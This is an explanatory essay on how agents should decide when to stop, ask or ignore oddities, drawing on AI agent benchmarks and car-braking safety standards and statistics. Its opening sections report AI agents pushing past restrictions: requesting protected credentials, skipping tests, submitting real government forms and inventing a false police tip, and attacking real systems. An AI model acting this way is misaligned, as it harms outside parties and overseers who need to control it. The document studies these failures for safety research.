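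Chen and colleagues tested eight models in 19,371 runs. When a fault required outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, but in about a third of runs they continued until they had used all 80 steps. The team calls this the evidence-action gap and attributes it to training that rewards agents for finishing tasks. Some agents also made unsafe requests to the system, such as attempts to read protected login details or skip existing tests. Every unsafe request the team detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

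Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of runs that used all 80 steps from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after the evidence was sufficient from 3.89% to 0.68%. Both figures fell by roughly four-fifths, which suggests that the tool reduced unsafe requests mainly by ending runs sooner. The tool also made clear to the model that leaving a task unfinished was acceptable. A required status line helped when tools returned useless results, for much the same reason.

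The tool also led agents to hand over a few tasks they could have completed after a retry. This seems worthwhile given how many futile runs it prevented, if the person receiving the requests has time for them.

The benefit was large for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. For that model, the team added ordinary code that detected the expected pattern of evidence and then prompted the agent to review the remaining work. With this code, 21.8% of tasks succeeded after someone repaired the fault, up from 7.6%. Such code can recognise only the kinds of fault its developers have described, so it would be less useful for an unforeseen refusal.

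Having the option to ask helped the GPT models in HiL-Bench much less. A likely reason is that a blocked action usually produces an error message, while a gap in a request does not. Agents also notice faulty tool outputs far more often when they come with an error message.

An agent can stop at the right time and still tell the next person too little. In ImpasseBench, agents asking for help almost always named the fault and the help they needed, but 35.7% of their requests only partly described their progress and testing. The person taking over would have to work out which changes the agent had made and whether it had tested them.

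### Claude's unintended actions on real sites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes similar behaviour by Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic groups the cases into four kinds: running commands on outside servers, submitting sensitive forms, reaching restricted data, and getting round limits in one of Claude's own tools. The forms included 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the government processed, according to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

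Anthropic's main explanation is what it calls "persistence". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude, when it cannot complete a task as given, "works around a restriction instead ...". Chen and colleagues found very similar behaviour in their tests, but here the restrictions belonged to outside organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test.

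The police tip had a different cause, because nothing had blocked the agent. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude invented a sighting and submitted it without a name or contact details. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

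Claude treated this gap in its instructions as permission. It should have asked or moved to another page, because it could not withdraw the tip and a false one might have misled a murder investigation. Skipping a randomly chosen page would have lost almost nothing. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic did not discover the submission until 28 September, more than ten weeks later, so nobody could interrupt the agent or correct the mistake promptly.

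Claude might have taken the sites for part of a test. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for the police tip, saying that Claude appears to have been "producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone. But Claude could have known that the police form was real and still treated filling it in as an exercise, without considering who would read it. Anthropic also cautioned that its view of these cases might change with further analysis.

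Evidence from earlier, more serious incidents suggests such a mistake would not be a full explanation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had attacked real systems. Researchers then edited the record of one incident to add stronger signs that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm had become more likely, but attacked anyway.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied agents that met warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its behaviour. Telling it correctly what the evaluation measured improved its behaviour substantially, and misstating the evaluation's purpose made its behaviour worse. All six models behaved worse in evaluations than in comparable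 real use, so benchmarks may exaggerate how often deployed agents push past a restriction.

After the October cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built software that blocked the actions in every case it had described. It acknowledged that alignment training alone was not yet enough. Like the fixed checks on airline bookings, these limits work even when the agent would not stop on its own.

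### The cost of asking

These failures strongly suggest that agents should ask more, but the benchmarks make asking look more useful than it usually is. Trinh and colleagues deliberately excluded gaps that an experienced programmer could fill with a common default, such as retrying a failed connection three times. Many gaps in ordinary work are of this kind, and filling them with a sensible guess is better than asking.

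Suppose a request leaves ten details unspecified. For nine of them, the agent has a default that is right 90% of the time, and a wrong guess takes ten minutes to fix, so guessing loses an average of one minute per detail. The tenth is which report to send to a client. If each question takes the user five minutes, asking about all ten takes 50 minutes, while guessing the first nine and asking about the report takes 14 on average. Guessing all ten would be worse than asking about the report, because a wrong guess there loses 24 minutes on average.

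Questions can also hold up work for much longer than they take to answer. An agent that starts a job in the evening and asks about a folder name ten minutes later may do nothing until morning. Frequent trivial questions make the user more likely to approve an important request without reading it, just as nurses respond more slowly to alarms after many needless ones.

Data on how often deployed agents ask questions and how often users interrupt those agents would best show how many questions users will accept. Zhang's figures measure misbehaviour instead. HiL-Bench reports averages of one to seven questions per task, but its tasks have deliberate gaps, so these averages are a poor guide to ordinary use.

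Users may also lose trust in an agent that guesses silently and does things they did not expect, and this loss is hard to measure. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) discusses users who accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their projects, and argues that a model's initiative can look like sabotage. Users have a better chance of telling initiative from sabotage if the agent reports its assumptions.

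An agent can interrupt the user less often without guessing blindly by saving its questions and sending them together. Suppose each interruption takes the user five minutes and each answer takes one. Four separate questions then take 24 minutes, while four in one message take nine. Most gaps in a request aren't apparent at the start, so the agent should explore first, make provisional choices it can reverse, and send the message just before the first action that would be hard to undo. If the message also lists those provisional choices, the user can correct them without another interruption.

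## Choosing the test cases

Before releasing an agent, a developer needs to test whether it ignores the right things, and the result depends heavily on the test cases. Suppose a developer tests two cars, one that brakes for everything and one that never brakes. On 100 hazardous objects, such as bags of rubble, the car that brakes for everything scores 100%, although on a real road it would also stop for harmless things like leaves. On 100 harmless objects, such as empty bags, the car that never brakes scores 100%. Averaged over the two tests, each car scores 50%, the same as deciding by coin toss.

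A matched pair solves this problem. The developer runs the same scene or task twice, once with a harmless oddity and once with a hazard that resembles it. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so both imaginary cars score zero.

The two versions must resemble each other, or an agent may pass by using a shortcut. A third car might brake for anything wider than half a metre. If the hazards are sofas and lorry tyres and the harmless objects are leaves and paper cups, it responds correctly to all of them without assessing what would cause damage. It fails when the pair is an empty bag and a bag of the same size full of rubble.

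The agent must also be able to detect the difference in time to act on it. An empty bag shifts in the wind and a full one does not, so a good car could tell them apart. If the bags looked and moved alike, the car could pass the test only by luck, and the sensible action would be the same for both.

A single score for pairs doesn't show which error the agent makes. One car might brake for 80 of 100 hazards and ignore 90 of their 100 harmless twins, while another brakes for 90 hazards and ignores 80 twins. Both would get between 70 and 80 pairs right. But if only 1 odd object in 10,000 is a hazard, the second car makes about 10,000 extra needless stops for each extra hazard it catches. Developers therefore need to report the two error rates separately.

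### A legal test of ignoring

A US rule, FMVSS 127, requires cars to ignore certain things. It covers automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked enough. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations, sets out nine hazard scenarios. In three of them the car approaches a dummy vehicle that is stopped, slower or braking, and in six it approaches a dummy pedestrian; it must not touch either. Two further tests contain nothing dangerous.

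In the steel-plate test, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate like those used to cover holes at roadworks. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, and lies flat in the middle of the car's path. Steel reflects radar strongly, so a poor system may mistake the plate for a stopped vehicle. In the other test, the car drives at 80 km/h between two dummy vehicles placed side by side, 4.5 metres apart, as it might between two parked cars.

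The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 m/s², to any braking by the driver. Testers run both tests with and without the driver braking. The limit applies only to the peak, so a car could brake at just under 0.25 g for two seconds, losing about 17 km/h, and still pass. A false warning is not a failure either, because the limit covers only braking.

Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wanted a limit of zero because passengers would notice a 0.25 g jolt and it might distract the driver. NHTSA refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 document that adopted the rule, because testers cannot easily separate light braking from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and because such braking is unlikely to cause a crash. The second reason is plausible if the braking is short. If two cars are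 travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 0.25 g for one second, the gap shrinks to about 17 metres, assuming that the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s².

The drive between two parked cars is paired with a hazard test in which the same type of dummy vehicle stands in the car's lane. Testers can run both at 80 km/h in daylight, so the main difference is where the dummies stand. A car that either braked for every stopped vehicle or ignored them all would fail one of the two tests. The steel plate has no matching hazard test, but a suitable one would use a steel block that covers the same area and stands half a metre high.

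### Why there are only two

NHTSA accepted that two tests could not cover every situation in which a car might brake for nothing. It chose these two because earlier systems were known to have trouble with them, and because drivers often encounter steel plates at roadworks and parked cars on both sides of city streets. It described the tests as a minimum and left the rest to manufacturers, who have a strong incentive to prevent false braking. NHTSA can also treat false braking as a safety defect if it happens too often.

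Several companies and trade groups opposed the tests. The Automotive Safety Council, which represents suppliers, argued that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test of false braking. The rule makes this easier than necessary because the plate is always the same size and the car always approaches it at 80 km/h. In most of the hazard tests, by contrast, NHTSA may choose any speed within a range. Volkswagen and Hyundai questioned whether the tests resembled real driving. Two other trade groups said that passing them would reveal little about how often a car brakes falsely on real roads.

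NHTSA replied that it should still run some tests even though it could not test everything, and that these two groups had suggested no further tests. Porsche had recommended following a United Nations regulation that includes curved roads and turns. NHTSA agreed that curves and turns were relevant but did not add them. A test for a known fault is worth having even if it covers little else, but passing two fixed tests is weak evidence that a car seldom brakes unnecessarily.

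The test conditions exclude most of the harmless oddities that cars meet. The road surface must be free of debris, so the car never encounters a plastic bag. Testers do not run tests in rain, fog or smoke, and the car does not pass under bridges or overhead signs. Apart from the test objects, nothing may stand within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path. These conditions make the results repeatable but leave the track far emptier than a city street.

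### Strict hazard tests can encourage false braking

Carmakers also argued that the hazard tests would cause false alarms. A car must avoid all contact with the dummy in every run that NHTSA chooses to make. Manufacturers asked for several attempts, such as five successes out of seven, but NHTSA (2024) refused. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' group, had warned that a ban on all contact might make braking too aggressive, because pedestrians are unpredictable. Mitsubishi gave the example of people who are about to cross illegally but stop when they see a car.

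NHTSA's figures show why this is difficult. To stop before hitting a pedestrian, a car travelling at 60 km/h has to start braking at 0.7 g about 1.2 seconds before it would otherwise reach them. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers 1.7 metres in that time. If the car would hit them a quarter of the way across its front, they are still more than a metre outside its path when it has to start braking. Someone who is about to stop may then look exactly like someone who will keep walking.

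In a matched test, the same dummy would start in the same place and walk at the same speed, but stop at the kerb. The rule has no such test. Its two false-braking tests take place in daylight with no pedestrians, while several of the hazard tests use a pedestrian in the dark. A car could therefore meet the standard and still brake for everyone who walks up to a kerb.

NHTSA concluded that manufacturers could meet the standard without excessive false braking, partly because a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid avoided the dummy in every pedestrian scenario. That result shows that a car on sale could handle the hazards, but not how the Corolla responds to people who stop.

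### A later deadline

The rule applies to most new cars built from 1 September 2029, but that date will probably change. The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. In March 2026, the government told the court that it was preparing a two-year extension (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November, NHTSA formally proposed moving the date to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite that title, the change is not final, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment.

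NHTSA now says the technology has progressed less than the agency expected. In its preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Two years earlier, it had defended the 2029 date by citing tests in which the share of cars that always avoided a stopped vehicle at 70 km/h rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, which called the extension "an unnecessary delay".

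The proposal also includes a request for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. Such data could show whether the strict hazard tests make cars brake when there is no hazard, which the steel plate and the parked cars cannot show.

### Known and unknown situations

Engineers also need a way to deal with situations that no test includes. The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. For example, a car may misread its surroundings when every sensor works as designed. The standard sorts situations by whether engineers have identified them and whether the car's behaviour in them is dangerous.

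| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers know the situation** | It drives over a steel plate without braking, as in tests | It brakes hard for steam, and engineers are working on a fix |
| **Engineers do not know the situation** | It passes a fallen kite correctly, though nobody has tested this | It would drive into a type of gate that nobody has tested |

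"Hazardous" has a different meaning here than before. A cloud of steam is harmless, but under ISO 21448 the situation is hazardous if a car brakes so hard for the steam that another vehicle hits the car, so false alarms count as well as misses. An annex to the 2021 draft of the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, gives an example of how to set and check an acceptable rate of false emergency braking.

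When engineers know that the car behaves dangerously in some situation, they can change the design, restrict where the car operates or have it hand over control. They can then test the car in that situation again, preferably with a harmless twin to check that the fix has not created a new false alarm. They have to search for the dangerous situations they don't yet know about. *Driving safety forward*, a summary from the British standards body BSI, describes a requirement to cover the intended operating environment well enough to discover unknown conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour. Methods include long road tests, simulation and monitoring after release.

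A safe situation can also become dangerous, as happened when a software release led Waymo's cars to start moving while school buses were still stopped. Engineers therefore have to repeat old tests after each release, including tests of parts they did not change.

NHTSA considered replacing its two false-braking tests with records of such work, which manufacturers would have kept to show that they had followed ISO 21448 or a similar standard. Mitsubishi objected that nobody could predict and document every false alarm. Fiat Chrysler said a safety rule should set objective criteria for the finished car, whatever process produced it. NHTSA kept the tests, but it still considered the records useful and said it could request them during an investigation. Requiring both would have been better, because a track test cannot cover unfamiliar situations and good records do not show that the finished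 car works.

### Making a case for what nobody tested

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The standard lists many topics that the developer must address or give a reason for leaving out, and an independent assessor checks the result. It doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe track tests.

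For objects on the road, part of a safety case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car responds correctly to the types of debris common in this city | Matched tests based on the city's records of road debris |
| It treats an object it cannot identify as solid unless it has good evidence that the object is soft | Tests with objects that the developers of the driving software have never seen |
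| It rarely meets a type of object missing from the tests | A count of new types per 1,000 km, which should fall as testing continues |
| The company will notice if any of these claims is wrong | Monitoring of every contact with an object, with a named person who can stop the fleet |

Only the first claim depends on having tested the right objects. The others concern what the car and the company do about objects nobody thought of. UL 4600 also requires measurements during operation that can show a claim is false. If a car damages itself on something it rated as soft, for instance, the claim about unidentified objects needs review, even if nobody was hurt.

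The main weakness of a safety case is that its argument can be persuasive but wrong. The company writes the case and chooses much of the evidence, so much depends on how well the assessor checks it. A car that treats every unidentified object as solid will also stop more often. A safety case that covered only collisions would not show this, so it needs a separate claim about needless braking.

### How the pole fault got through

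A low damage score let a Waymo car hit a utility pole in Phoenix. Philip Koopman, a main author of UL 4600, asked how that score could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing and been discovered only through a crash. Waymo's recall filing does not explain this.

Koopman's partial explanation is that the car was pulling over when it hit the pole. He expects that it could have driven down the middle of the alley without difficulty. In ordinary driving the planned path rarely runs through a pole, so the wrong score would make no difference. The crash also depended on the missing map edge and the lack of other objects nearby. If each of these three conditions held independently in one pole encounter in 20, all three would coincide once in 8,000 encounters. A simulation can impose all three at once, so it can find such a fault faster than road testing.

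He also guessed that the software stores a setting for whether the car may hit each type of object, and that somebody set the one for utility poles wrongly. If so, a reviewer could have found the error by reading the list of settings. Simulating 40 types of object in the car's path during five manoeuvres, with and without a mapped edge and with and without another object nearby, would take only 800 runs. Each solid object could be paired with a harmless one that looks similar, such as a cardboard tube the size of a pole, to check that the car does not avoid everything.

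The developer would need to test more if the cause were instead a trained network that estimates the damage from sensor data. Such a network may give one pole a high score and the next a low one, depending on the pole's colour or the light, so the developer would have to vary the poles as well as the manoeuvres. In either case, Koopman argues that validation has to cover every mode of operation, including unusual ones such as ending a trip early.

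### Pairs for language-model agents

The equivalent for a language-model agent is a task with two versions, one containing a harmless oddity and the other a hazard that looks similar. Several current tests include part of this design.

| Test | Harmless cases | Hazardous cases | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentAbstain | Tasks the agent should carry out | The same tasks with one detail changed | Stopping at every oddity |
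| HiL-Bench | None for needless questions | Tasks with three to five gaps | Asking about complete requests |
| NotInject | Harmless prompts with suspicious words | None | Letting real attacks through |
| IH-Challenge | Harmless requests that look forbidden | Attempts to override an instruction | Errors during long tasks with tools |
| Status-line test by Sethi and colleagues | None | Unusable tool results | Rejecting good results |
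| Search and calculation tests by Yang and colleagues | Correct tool results | Corrupted results for the same questions | Rejecting correct results that look strange |

AgentAbstain comes closest to matched testing, but the version of a task that an agent should complete may contain nothing odd. In the example about a policy briefing, the file and the official register agree in one version and conflict in the other. An agent that stopped at any discrepancy would pass both versions. To test whether an agent ignores what it safely can, the benchmark would need a third version with a harmless discrepancy, perhaps a register that lists the same approved draft under a slightly different title.

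The skipped certificate check shows how such a test could work.

| Version | What the agent finds | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The download passes its certificate check | Install the file |
| Harmless oddity | The check was skipped, but the file matches the publisher's checksum | Install the file |
| Hazard | The check was skipped, and the file does not match | Leave the file alone and tell the user |

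An agent that stops at every warning gets the ordinary version and the hazard right, so it would get full marks on a test with only those two. An agent that ignores every warning fails only on the hazard. The harmless oddity separates an agent that checks the file from one that stops at the word "warning". The developer should also read the log of tool calls, because an agent that installs the file before comparing the checksums makes the same mistake in both odd versions, even though the mistake does harm only in the hazard.

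Public benchmarks have the weakness that the Automotive Safety Council saw in the steel plate. Once developers know the cases, they can train a model to pass them, deliberately or not. Keeping some pairs private helps, as does changing the wording, file names and tools between runs. If half of all tasks contain a hazard, an agent that becomes suspicious of everything may do well in the test but badly at ordinary work, where almost every oddity is harmless. Developers can expose this problem by hiding a few pairs among many routine tasks.

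Real incidents are a good source of new pairs of test cases. After Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, a developer could build two copies of the page, one with a form that appears to reach detectives and one with the same form clearly marked as a training exercise. Both would run on a closed network, so a form submitted by mistake would reach nobody. A model trained to avoid all forms would fail on the exercise, and one that treated every page as an exercise would fail on the apparently real form.

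## How much testing a low miss rate needs

A small set of test cases reveals little about rare misses, even if the cases are well chosen. An agent that misses one hazard in 50 still has a 13% chance of getting through 100 hazardous cases without a miss.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent misses each hazard with probability p, and the test cases are independent. The chance that it gets through n hazards without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

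(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If an agent handles 300 hazards without a miss, the developer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 hazards without a miss, or about 47,000 if the agent misses one of them.

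An agent needs a miss rate far below the target to pass such a test reliably. One that misses 1 hazard in 10,000 on average would face 30,000 hazards without missing any only 5% of the time, and one that misses 1 in 100,000 would do so 74% of the time.

If only 1 odd object in 10,000 is a hazard, a car would have to encounter 300 million odd objects to find 30,000 hazards. The same formula applies to false alarms, but 30,000 harmless objects are easy to find, so a developer can show that an agent rarely raises false alarms long before showing that it rarely misses hazards.

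### Counting road miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND. It uses the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years.

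If self-driving cars do cause deaths, estimating their death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles of driving. If they are 20% safer than human drivers, a test needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough evidence that the cars match the human injury rate.

Waymo has nearly reached the first figure, 275 million miles. Its *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The 275 million applies only if nobody has died, but the page counts fatal crashes together with serious-injury crashes. For the two combined, it reports 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. This is strong evidence about ordinary city driving, but the human figures exclude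 freeways, where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes. Waymo also collected these miles from a service that was already carrying passengers, so they do not show that a company could gather such evidence before release.

Miles driven are an indirect measure of what an agent can safely ignore. A mile where nothing unusual happens doesn't test this, and a fleet could drive millions of miles and encounter very few flooded roads.

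### Making hazards more common in tests

Simulation can present 30,000 hazards without putting anyone at risk, and a developer can make the difficult ones more frequent than they are on real roads. Suppose 1 hazard in 1,000 is a dark object on a wet road at night, and a car misses 5% of these but no other hazards. Its overall miss rate is 1 in 20,000, so a test of 20,000 randomly chosen hazards would produce one miss on average, while a test of 1,000 dark objects would produce about 50. The developer would then divide the measured 5% miss rate by 1,000 to get the overall rate.

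This method is called importance sampling. In general, each case counts in proportion to how often it occurs in reality, divided by how often it occurs in the test:

estimated miss rate = (1/n) · Σ (real frequency of case i / test frequency of case i) × missᵢ

where missᵢ is 1 if the agent misses the hazard and 0 otherwise. The result depends on knowing the real frequencies. If dark objects are actually 1 hazard in 100, the true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, ten times the estimate. The saving in this example also depends on the assumption that the car never misses the other 99.9% of hazards. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those would still take about 30,000 of them. Importance sampling is therefore a cheap way to measure a known weakness, but it is much less helpful for ruling out unknown ones.

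Another method, called splitting, breaks a rare failure into stages. The developer runs the simulation until the car comes dangerously close to an object, saves that moment, and restarts many copies from it with small variations. If 1 run in 100 reaches such a moment and 1 restart in 100 ends in a collision, the collision rate is 1 in 10,000, which a few thousand runs can roughly estimate. This works for failures that build up gradually, such as braking slightly too late. It would not help if the car gives a utility pole a low damage score, because nothing seems to go wrong until the car hits the pole.

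Both methods also assume that the agent fails in the simulator as it would in reality. If steam looks less solid in simulated lidar data than in real data, even a million runs will give the wrong false-alarm rate. Developers can check the assumption by repeating a sample of the simulated cases on a track. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies to supplement road miles, but warned that even these might not establish safety before release.

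### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The rule of three applies when an agent's threshold is already fixed. A developer can instead use labelled cases to choose the threshold, with a guarantee about the next case. One way to do this is conformal prediction, which KnowNo used to decide when a robot should ask for help. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended conformal prediction to losses of any size up to a known maximum.

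To limit misses, the developer first collects n hazards and records the agent's estimated probability for each. The loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the misses and calculates

(n × observed risk + B) / (n + 1)

where the observed risk is the average loss and B is the largest possible loss, here 1. The developer then chooses the highest threshold at which this figure is no greater than the target. With 500 hazards and a target of 1%, the results might look like this.

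| Threshold | Misses among 500 hazards | Corrected risk | Meets the 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 2/501 = 0.40% | Yes |
| 1% | 4 | 5/501 = 0.998% | Yes |
| 2% | 5 | 6/501 = 1.20% | No |
| 5% | 12 | 13/501 = 2.59% | No |

The developer would choose a threshold of 1%. The formula allows at most four misses in 500, even though five would be exactly 1%, because it counts the next hazard as a miss.

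The proof depends on that precaution. Suppose the developer also had the next hazard and chose a threshold that kept the average loss over all 501 within the target. If the cases are exchangeable (every order is equally likely), the next hazard is equally likely to be any of the 501, so its expected loss is also within the target. In practice the developer doesn't know the next loss and has to assume it is as large as possible. The resulting threshold is at least as cautious as the one based on all 501, and a more cautious threshold never causes additional misses.

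The set should contain only hazards, because otherwise an agent could meet the target by ignoring everything. Limiting misses does not limit false alarms, so the method may choose a threshold so low that the agent stops for nearly everything.

*NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to automatic controllers, states the further condition that the most cautious setting must meet the target in every case. An agent that fails to register a hazard breaks this condition, because an object with no estimated probability stays below every threshold. If perception misses five of the 500 hazards, no threshold can meet the 1% target, and the method falls back on the most cautious setting, which still misses those five.

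### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over the calibration cases and the new case, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many developers each drew 500 hazards and set a threshold this way, their agents would miss at most 1% of new hazards on average. But any one developer might have drawn unusually easy hazards. When the rule allows four misses in 500, there is a 44% chance that the chosen threshold misses more than 1% of hazards, and about a 3% chance that it misses more than 2%. To be 95% sure that its agent misses at most 1%, a developer could allow only one miss in the 500.

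Angelopoulos and colleagues saw this kind of variation when they set a threshold for software that marks growths in images of the gut. They aimed to miss no more than 10% of the pixels in each growth on average. They split the images at random 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 images to set the threshold and 781 to test it. The software missed 9.87% on average, but the standard deviation between splits was 1.14 percentage points, so the miss rate probably exceeded 10% in a large share of the splits. Some of this variation came from testing on only 781 images.

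The weaker guarantee explains why the method seems to need fewer cases than the rule of three. For a target miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the method requires only 9,999 hazards without a miss, the same minimum as KnowNo, while the rule of three requires about 30,000. But an agent with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the 9,999-hazard test 37% of the time.

The guarantee also does not cover each kind of hazard separately. If 1% of hazards are holes in the road, an agent could miss every hole and nothing else and still meet a 1% target. A developer could set a separate threshold for each kind, but a 1% target would then require at least 99 examples of each, or 1,980 for 20 kinds. Developers also cannot collect examples of kinds that nobody has thought of.

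### When the test setting differs from the real one

Even the average guarantee can fail when conditions change. *MOON* (2026) tested an alarm for robots that follow written directions through simulated buildings. A judge model estimates whether the robot has left its route. If the judge's score passes a threshold, the software clears the robot's memory of what it has seen and switches to a second set of learned behaviours.

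The team took 635 runs that the robot had completed without help, recorded the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the 573rd smallest of these scores. At most 10% of runs that would have succeeded should then raise an alarm. In the test, 152 of 1,173 such runs (13.0%) raised one. The calibration runs used new routes in buildings from the training data, while the test used unfamiliar buildings. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 50. However, the test covered only 11 buildings, so a few difficult ones could have had a large effect. On another set of directions, the false-alarm rate was 8.0%, compared with a nominal 7.5%.

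False alarms did harm, since 68 of the 152 runs they interrupted then failed. But the alarm's larger weakness was that it missed 43.7% of the runs that failed without help. The guarantee did not limit these misses, because the team had calibrated the threshold only on successful runs. Some of the missed failures were not detectable as departures from the route. Even an alarm that used the robot's true distance from the route caught only 76.3% of failures.

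When the team used the same threshold for a different task, finding objects, it acknowledged that the guarantee no longer applied. The alarm and recovery system still raised the success rate from 40.7% to 57.2%. A threshold can remain useful when its guarantee no longer applies, but the developer has to measure its error rates again.

### Correcting for changed conditions

If a developer knows how conditions have changed, it can give more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. Suppose 50 of the 500 hazards were at night, but half of the hazards after release will be. Each night case then counts as 5 and each day case as about 0.56. The price is a loss of precision, because a few cases now have a large influence on the result. The usual formula for the effective number of cases is

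effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which gives 180 here instead of 500. The weighted version of conformal risk control also becomes stricter for new hazards at night. It allows no misses among the 500 when it sets the threshold for one of these, compared with four before. Weighting cannot help with a kind of hazard that never appeared in the calibration set, since there is nothing to weight.

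A developer can leave a margin for unknown hazards. If 0.5% of future hazards might be of new kinds that the agent always misses, an overall target of 1% leaves about 0.5% for the known kinds. With 500 hazards, the developer can then allow one miss instead of four. If more than 1% of future hazards are of these new kinds, no margin is large enough.

Another approach adjusts the threshold during use. With a 1% target, the software might lower the threshold by 0.99 of a step after each miss and raise it by 0.01 of a step after each hazard the agent catches. The threshold then settles only when the agent misses about one hazard in 100, even if conditions keep changing. This approach suits frequent, minor hazards but would be a poor choice for a rare disaster, because the agent becomes more cautious only after a miss, and a long run of successes makes it less cautious. Someone also has to tell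 the software about every miss.

### When more caution can make things worse

Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the agent becomes more cautious. Misses satisfy this condition, but total harm can rise because braking for more objects also causes more rear-end collisions. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without this condition, the true average loss can be close to the maximum possible loss, whatever the target.

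One proposed fix is to replace each case's loss at a given setting with its highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make it useless. Suppose a miss has a loss of 1, a needless stop in traffic has a loss of 0.05, and the most cautious setting stops for everything. Every harmless object then has a loss of at least 0.05 at every setting, so no setting can meet a target of 1%.

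*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this correction with one that adjusts only the average loss across all the cases. Adjusting only the average gives a lower risk curve but makes no allowance for a limited number of cases. Its guarantee holds only as the number of cases grows very large, so it gives little assurance to a developer with 500. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on stability, which is how much the result changes when the developer leaves out one case while choosing the setting. The guarantee weakens if a single case can change the result greatly, which may often happen when the calibration set contains only a few serious hazards.

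Agents that act over many steps make this harder, because their choices affect what they encounter next. A coding agent that stops to investigate a warning may open files it would otherwise not have seen, including some with hostile instructions. Cases recorded at the old threshold do not include those files, so the developer has to run the agent again at the new threshold.

*MOON* partly avoids this problem by treating each run as one case and counting only the first alarm. Before that alarm, the robot acts as it would have without the judge, so the threshold cannot affect what it sees. The guarantee about interruptions does not cover how well the robot acts afterwards. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses the wider problem by controlling how the agent chooses its actions, rather than the loss from each action. Expected loss may then rise as caution increases, so this method also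 needs more than the original proof.

### Repeated runs and new versions

Running a language-model agent 100 times on each of 300 tasks produces 30,000 results, but not 30,000 independent ones. If the agent overlooks a skipped certificate check once, it will probably overlook it in many of the other 99 runs. With m runs per task and a correlation ρ between runs of the same task, the effective number of cases is roughly

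total runs / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

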